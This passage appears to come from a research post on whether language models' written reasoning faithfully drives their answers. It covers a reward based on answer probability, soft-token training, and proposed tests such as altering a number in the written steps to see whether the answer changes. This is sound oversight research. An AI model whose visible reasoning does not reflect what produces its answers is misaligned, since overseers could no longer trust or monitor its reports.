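where $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the model's different attempts at the same question. Suppose that a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three other attempts. The average is 0.35, so the reward is $\log(0.8/0.35) \approx 0.83$. If the reasoning made no difference to the answer, the reward would be zero. On the science questions, this training recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the saving in length.

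Soft-token training doesn't reward brevity, so it might not have the same effect. Butt and colleagues' soft-trained models did slightly better with hard tokens than with soft ones, so their answers don't seem to depend on information that only a blend of tokens can carry. Soft Teacher Forcing also trains the model to predict every token of a human-readable solution, which should keep its text close to ordinary written reasoning.

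Researchers could check both methods by having soft-trained and ordinarily trained models write out solutions to the same problems. They could calculate the score above for each model, or change a number in the written steps and see how often the final answer changes to match. If the soft-trained model's answers followed its written steps less often, that text would be a poorer guide to its behaviour, even if it was easy to read.
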